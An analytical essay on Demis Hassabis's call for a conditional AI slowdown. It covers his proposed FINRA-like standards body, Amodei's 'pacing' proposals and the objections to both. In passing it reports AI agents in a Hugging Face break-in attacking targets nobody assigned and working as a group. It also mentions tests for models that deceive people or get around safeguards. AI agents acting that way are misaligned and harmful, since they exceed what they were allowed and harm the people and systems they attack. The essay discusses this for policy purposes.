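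The value of racing alone is the hardest to estimate, and people who disagree about Hassabis's sincerity may be disagreeing about this value. An executive who thinks the first company to reach AGI will dominate everyone else would put it at 5 or higher. One who thinks a rushed AGI could also be a disaster for its makers would put it lower. Hassabis talks like the second kind of executive. Stanford GSB (2026) reports that he worries about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) reports that he spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and other lab leaders on his plan for a standards body before he published it. That took more effort than answering a question on stage, but critics of such proposals suspect that the big labs want rules that protect their position, and a company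 with that motive would lobby too.

### Who decides now

Google is the company in the race, and Hassabis now has less authority there. On 5 August 2026 he moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and the development of Gemini. According to Nolan, Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Sundar Pichai. Hassabis told staff that he believed AGI was close and that he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

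Employees and Google disagree about how much changed. One engineer told Nolan that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for a while, and another said they had never seen him walk around the area where the Gemini team worked. Google's spokesperson said that Hassabis was frequently in the London office, that his new role was expanded, and that the lab would keep its research autonomy.

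When Hassabis spoke at Davos in January, he could have given the order to stop Gemini, though he would have needed Pichai's backing. Someone else would give that order now. His view still carries weight with governments and scientists, and he may find it easier to argue for a slowdown without release dates to meet (he told staff that he wanted time to focus on the big picture). But his answer is a less reliable guide than it was in January to what Google would do if its rivals stopped, and Pichai and Kavukcuoglu could now answer that question better.

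### What would make the promise testable

Hardly anything Google does could show that Hassabis's statement was false. If the company keeps racing, he can reply that not everyone in the world has agreed to stop, and he will almost certainly be right.

To be testable, Hassabis's condition would first have to name the parties, because "the whole world" can always include one more developer who hasn't signed. A list of the American and Chinese labs that matter would let outsiders see when the condition was met, but Google hasn't published one. Hassabis's July 2026 plan refers to a slowdown among the frontier labs, which is narrower than what he told Chang but doesn't define which labs count as frontier.

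It would also need a trigger, so that everyone knows when to slow down and by how much. Under Hassabis's plan, labs would share new models with a standards body 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown if testing uncovered major risks, Semafor reports. But "major" needs a definition. Without one, people could argue over whether a risk qualifies, as they did over whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was "deployed".

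Verification is a bigger gap. According to Fortune, the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that can confirm a slowdown is happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. In the two-lab example, this would raise *p* above one half. Testers given a finished model a month before its release would learn a good deal about that model, but little about how fast the lab was training the next one. Google could start on its own by saying which records of its computing use it would open to inspectors if its rivals did the same. As far as reporting shows, it has made no such public offer.

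Finally, the promise would have to come from the company in writing. No such commitment from Google is known, and Hassabis's plan is a proposal for what the industry and the US government should do. A written commitment would at least outlast a change of chief executive, but Google might still withdraw it, as it withdrew its written weapons pledge by publishing a new version of its principles. A commitment to slow down would need something to deter companies from leaving, such as a long notice period or a penalty that the other labs could enforce.

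## How the idea became a proposal in 2026, and how it compares with calls for a pause

At Davos, Hassabis said he would back a pause if everyone joined it, but he had no plan for getting them to join. He published part of such a plan on 14 July 2026. Two months later, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said AI development should slow down, and Hassabis broadly agreed.

### The July essay

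In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis argues that people can deal with the technical risks of AI, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space". He thinks people aren't giving themselves either, because companies and countries are racing and "advances on the frontier are outpacing our understanding of the technology".

His remedy is an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers, under the supervision of a government agency. Hassabis wants the AI industry to provide most of the money for his version, because the body would have to hire expensive engineers and run tests on a lot of computing power. Independent technical experts and open-source developers would have seats on the board. The plan would work roughly like this:

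1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them, and updates both as AI improves. Any model above the threshold is "frontier-class", and its developer is a Frontier Lab. Weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. Frontier Labs voluntarily share new models with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests whether each model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tries to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
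4. The labs help to design the early tests. Later the body writes its own and keeps them secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass.
5. Once the tests work well, passing them becomes a condition for releasing a frontier model in the United States, whichever country it comes from.

The voluntary stage is weak because "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a lab could comply by handing over its model the day before launch. The later legal requirement is much stronger, and it gives foreign developers who want American customers a reason to take part.

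Hassabis gives the slowdown half a sentence. He writes that the labs and the body could ratchet the system up "if the seriousness of the situation demands", including by "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He doesn't say who would deem it necessary. It could be the board, the government or the labs themselves, and they would probably decide very differently. Semafor reported that major risks found in testing would trigger a slowdown, which is a natural reading, but Hassabis doesn't tie a slowdown to any test result. He also doesn't say how much the labs would slow, for how long, or how anyone would check.

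The timing of the tests is also a problem. Hassabis lists "recursively self-improving systems", meaning AI that helps build better AI, among future dangers. But a lab could use a powerful model in-house for months to develop its successor before giving the testers anything. A body that wanted to slow this down would need to see how labs use their models internally.

The plan was taken seriously at first. Within a week the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that industry and government could soon agree on a body like FINRA, and that early design choices would determine whether it worked.

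### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In June, before Hassabis published his plan, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and it promised to help build the systems that a credible pause would need. OpenAI argued for a different approach that same week.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities, Axios reported. By late July, more than 1,200 lab employees had signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, according to Fortune. On 6 September, Sloan (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in *Pacing consensus*. Pachocki believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, and he hoped that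 voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace.

On 12 September Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down now. First, AI was advancing drastically faster than before the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together as a fanatical group, on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is a personal estimate, and he gives no calculation for it, but it is based on a real incident.

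He proposed three steps, which labs and governments could take out of order:

- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
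- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

"Pacing does not mean halting model training," Amodei wrote. Labs would keep improving their models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

He also explained that he hadn't supported slowing down in 2023 because researchers could have done little with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much. Studying their alignment risks, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the relevant failures, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

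Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). Hassabis then posted that the "direction is correct" but the details needed refining, as reported in Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In July he had treated a slowdown as something to hold in reserve, but he now backed the direction of a plan to start one immediately.

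### Objections and replies

President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the predictions irresponsible and said that the fear of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". The Straits Times reported both remarks in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A slowdown might reduce Nvidia's chip sales, but Huang has a point that nobody can measure the chance of such a disaster. Hassabis argues that this uncertainty makes caution the sensible strategy, because the stakes are so high and even the experts disagree.

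Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. An agreement among the biggest companies to slow down does resemble a cartel in one respect, since rivals would be agreeing to limit what they produce, which competition law generally forbids. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

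Hassabis's design partly addresses Gomez's concern. Companies below the frontier would be exempt, any company could join by building a good enough model, and a slowdown at the frontier would give smaller rivals a chance to catch up. But the big labs would pay for the body and help write its first tests, and the body would decide where the frontier begins. If it set the threshold low, smaller companies would face costs that the largest could easily afford. Government supervision is the main protection against this.

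Many people who worry about AI risk share the concern about who writes the rules. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and other groups in a letter to Senate leaders. They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards, with mandatory audits by independent examiners. They also asked Congress to let states keep stronger laws. Hassabis wants his tests to become compulsory eventually, so he and these groups disagree less about the final goal than about who should be in charge until then.

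China is a harder problem. Amodei's plan addresses it in the third step, which is an attempt to bring in authoritarian governments, but labs in democracies could start slowing down before China agreed to anything. The Toda Peace Institute, replying to an earlier essay by Amodei, argued that governance of such large risks can't be limited to a coalition of democracies, and proposed a United Nations process to work out verification. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that Washington and Beijing agree to limit the electrical capacity of new data centres. This would be crude, but inspectors can see a data centre far more easily than they can measure the pace of research inside it.

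### What has happened since September

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. The three companies had been discussing it before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

The labs then dropped federal oversight, an important part of the proposal. By late September they were planning to run a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" themselves, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* put the hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or early 2027. Without government backing, the body would have trouble enforcing a slowdown and might break competition law by trying. It would also be more open to Gomez's criticism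 than what Hassabis proposed in July.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions possible future laws. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

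The Hugging Face attack was close to the medium-sized accident that Hassabis had thought might move governments, but so far it has changed lab leaders' minds more than government policy. The White House did set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which may build some trust but doesn't slow AI development. Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

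The labs were still far from a joint slowdown, as the same essay shows. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but Amodei was still asking for legislation to govern the pace of development, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The clearest case of a lab slowing down is still OpenAI, which paused its model training after the break-in. OpenAI paused alone and in response to an accident, and by the day of the accord it was launching a large set of products to make its AI more independent.

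### How Hassabis's condition changed

In January Hassabis told Emily Chang that a pause by one company, one country or the whole West would be no use. In a July essay he proposed that an American body might coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs, and in September he endorsed the direction of a plan in which democracies could go first. He doesn't mention his January objection in the July essay or explain why a narrower agreement would now be worth having.

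The change may be smaller than it looks. Chang had asked about a pause, and Hassabis immediately softened his answer to a call for minimum international standards. In July he wrote that the American framework would be "a strong starting point" for shared international standards, so he may see it as a way to get the worldwide agreement he wanted. He may also have concluded that time was running out. But he evidently sees some value in the power to coordinate a slowdown among a few labs, which would have little value if a slowdown were useless until the whole world joined.

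A simple calculation suggests that Hassabis was too pessimistic in January. If American labs are *L* months ahead of Chinese labs and slow to a fraction *s* of their normal speed while the Chinese labs continue at full speed, the Chinese labs catch up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. With the six-month lead he estimated in January, they would catch up in 6 months if the American labs stopped completely and in 18 months if the American labs slowed to two-thirds speed.

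If the American labs have a lead of *L* months and slow down without China, their progress will be exactly *L* months behind where it would otherwise have been when the Chinese labs catch up. This is true however much they slow down. With a six-month lead, for example, they could work at two-thirds speed for 18 months and make 12 months of progress before the Chinese labs caught up. A slowdown without China can therefore delay American progress by no more than the length of the lead, unless the American labs are willing to fall behind. Six months would be useful, but it is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

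He hopes to get that time without giving up America's lead, which is presumably one reason he wants to keep restricting chip exports to China. The calculation may also be too pessimistic, because Chinese labs learn a lot from American models and might progress somewhat more slowly if those models did. Even so, China's participation matters much more for a long slowdown than for a short one.

### Where he disagrees with supporters of a pause

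The Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 letter with a Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The table compares these proposals with those of Hassabis, Anthropic and Amodei.

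| Proposal | Who must join | What slows or stops | When it starts | Verification | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All key developers; governments step in if needed | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At once | Required, but no inspector named | At least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No parties named | Development of superintelligence | At once | No method given | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
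| Hassabis, January 2026 | The whole world | Development of bigger models | When everyone agrees | No method given | No length given |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | The world's top AI companies | Advanced AI development, by slowing or pausing | An option for later | Anthropic would help to develop it | Temporary |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Frontier labs, through a US body | Pace of development | "If deemed necessary" | Model tests before release; nothing on pace | No length given |
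| Amodei, September 2026 | Labs in democracies, then other countries if possible | Pace of capability gains; training continues | At once | Evaluators inside each lab | No fixed term; a year or two would help |

Hassabis and supporters of a pause largely agree that everyone should have to join. The 2023 letter, the July 2026 march and Hassabis's answer at Davos all concerned a joint halt.

Hassabis's July plan and the Statement on Superintelligence differ on what should happen while nobody knows whether more powerful AI is safe. Hassabis himself writes that nobody knows for sure what will happen and that the experts disagree. His plan would let labs keep developing more powerful AI unless someone decides that the danger is serious enough to slow down, while the Statement would stop development until scientists broadly agree that it's safe.

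Part of this comes from different expectations about the research. Hassabis is confident that scientists can solve the technical problems if they have enough time, and in November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's best argument for slowing down now is that current models can teach researchers a lot about alignment, but researchers could also study those models during a pause. To show that pacing is better than pausing, he must also argue that some important problems will appear only in more capable models, so researchers have to keep building them to learn how to make them safe. Supporters of a pause can accept that claim and reply that it is a reason to worry about building them.

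Both sides also want the benefits of AI, and Hassabis compares AGI to electricity and fire. The Statement would delay any benefits that only superintelligence could provide, but it would allow specialised tools like AlphaFold. In this respect, it is closer than the July essay to Hassabis's original plan of building narrow tools first.
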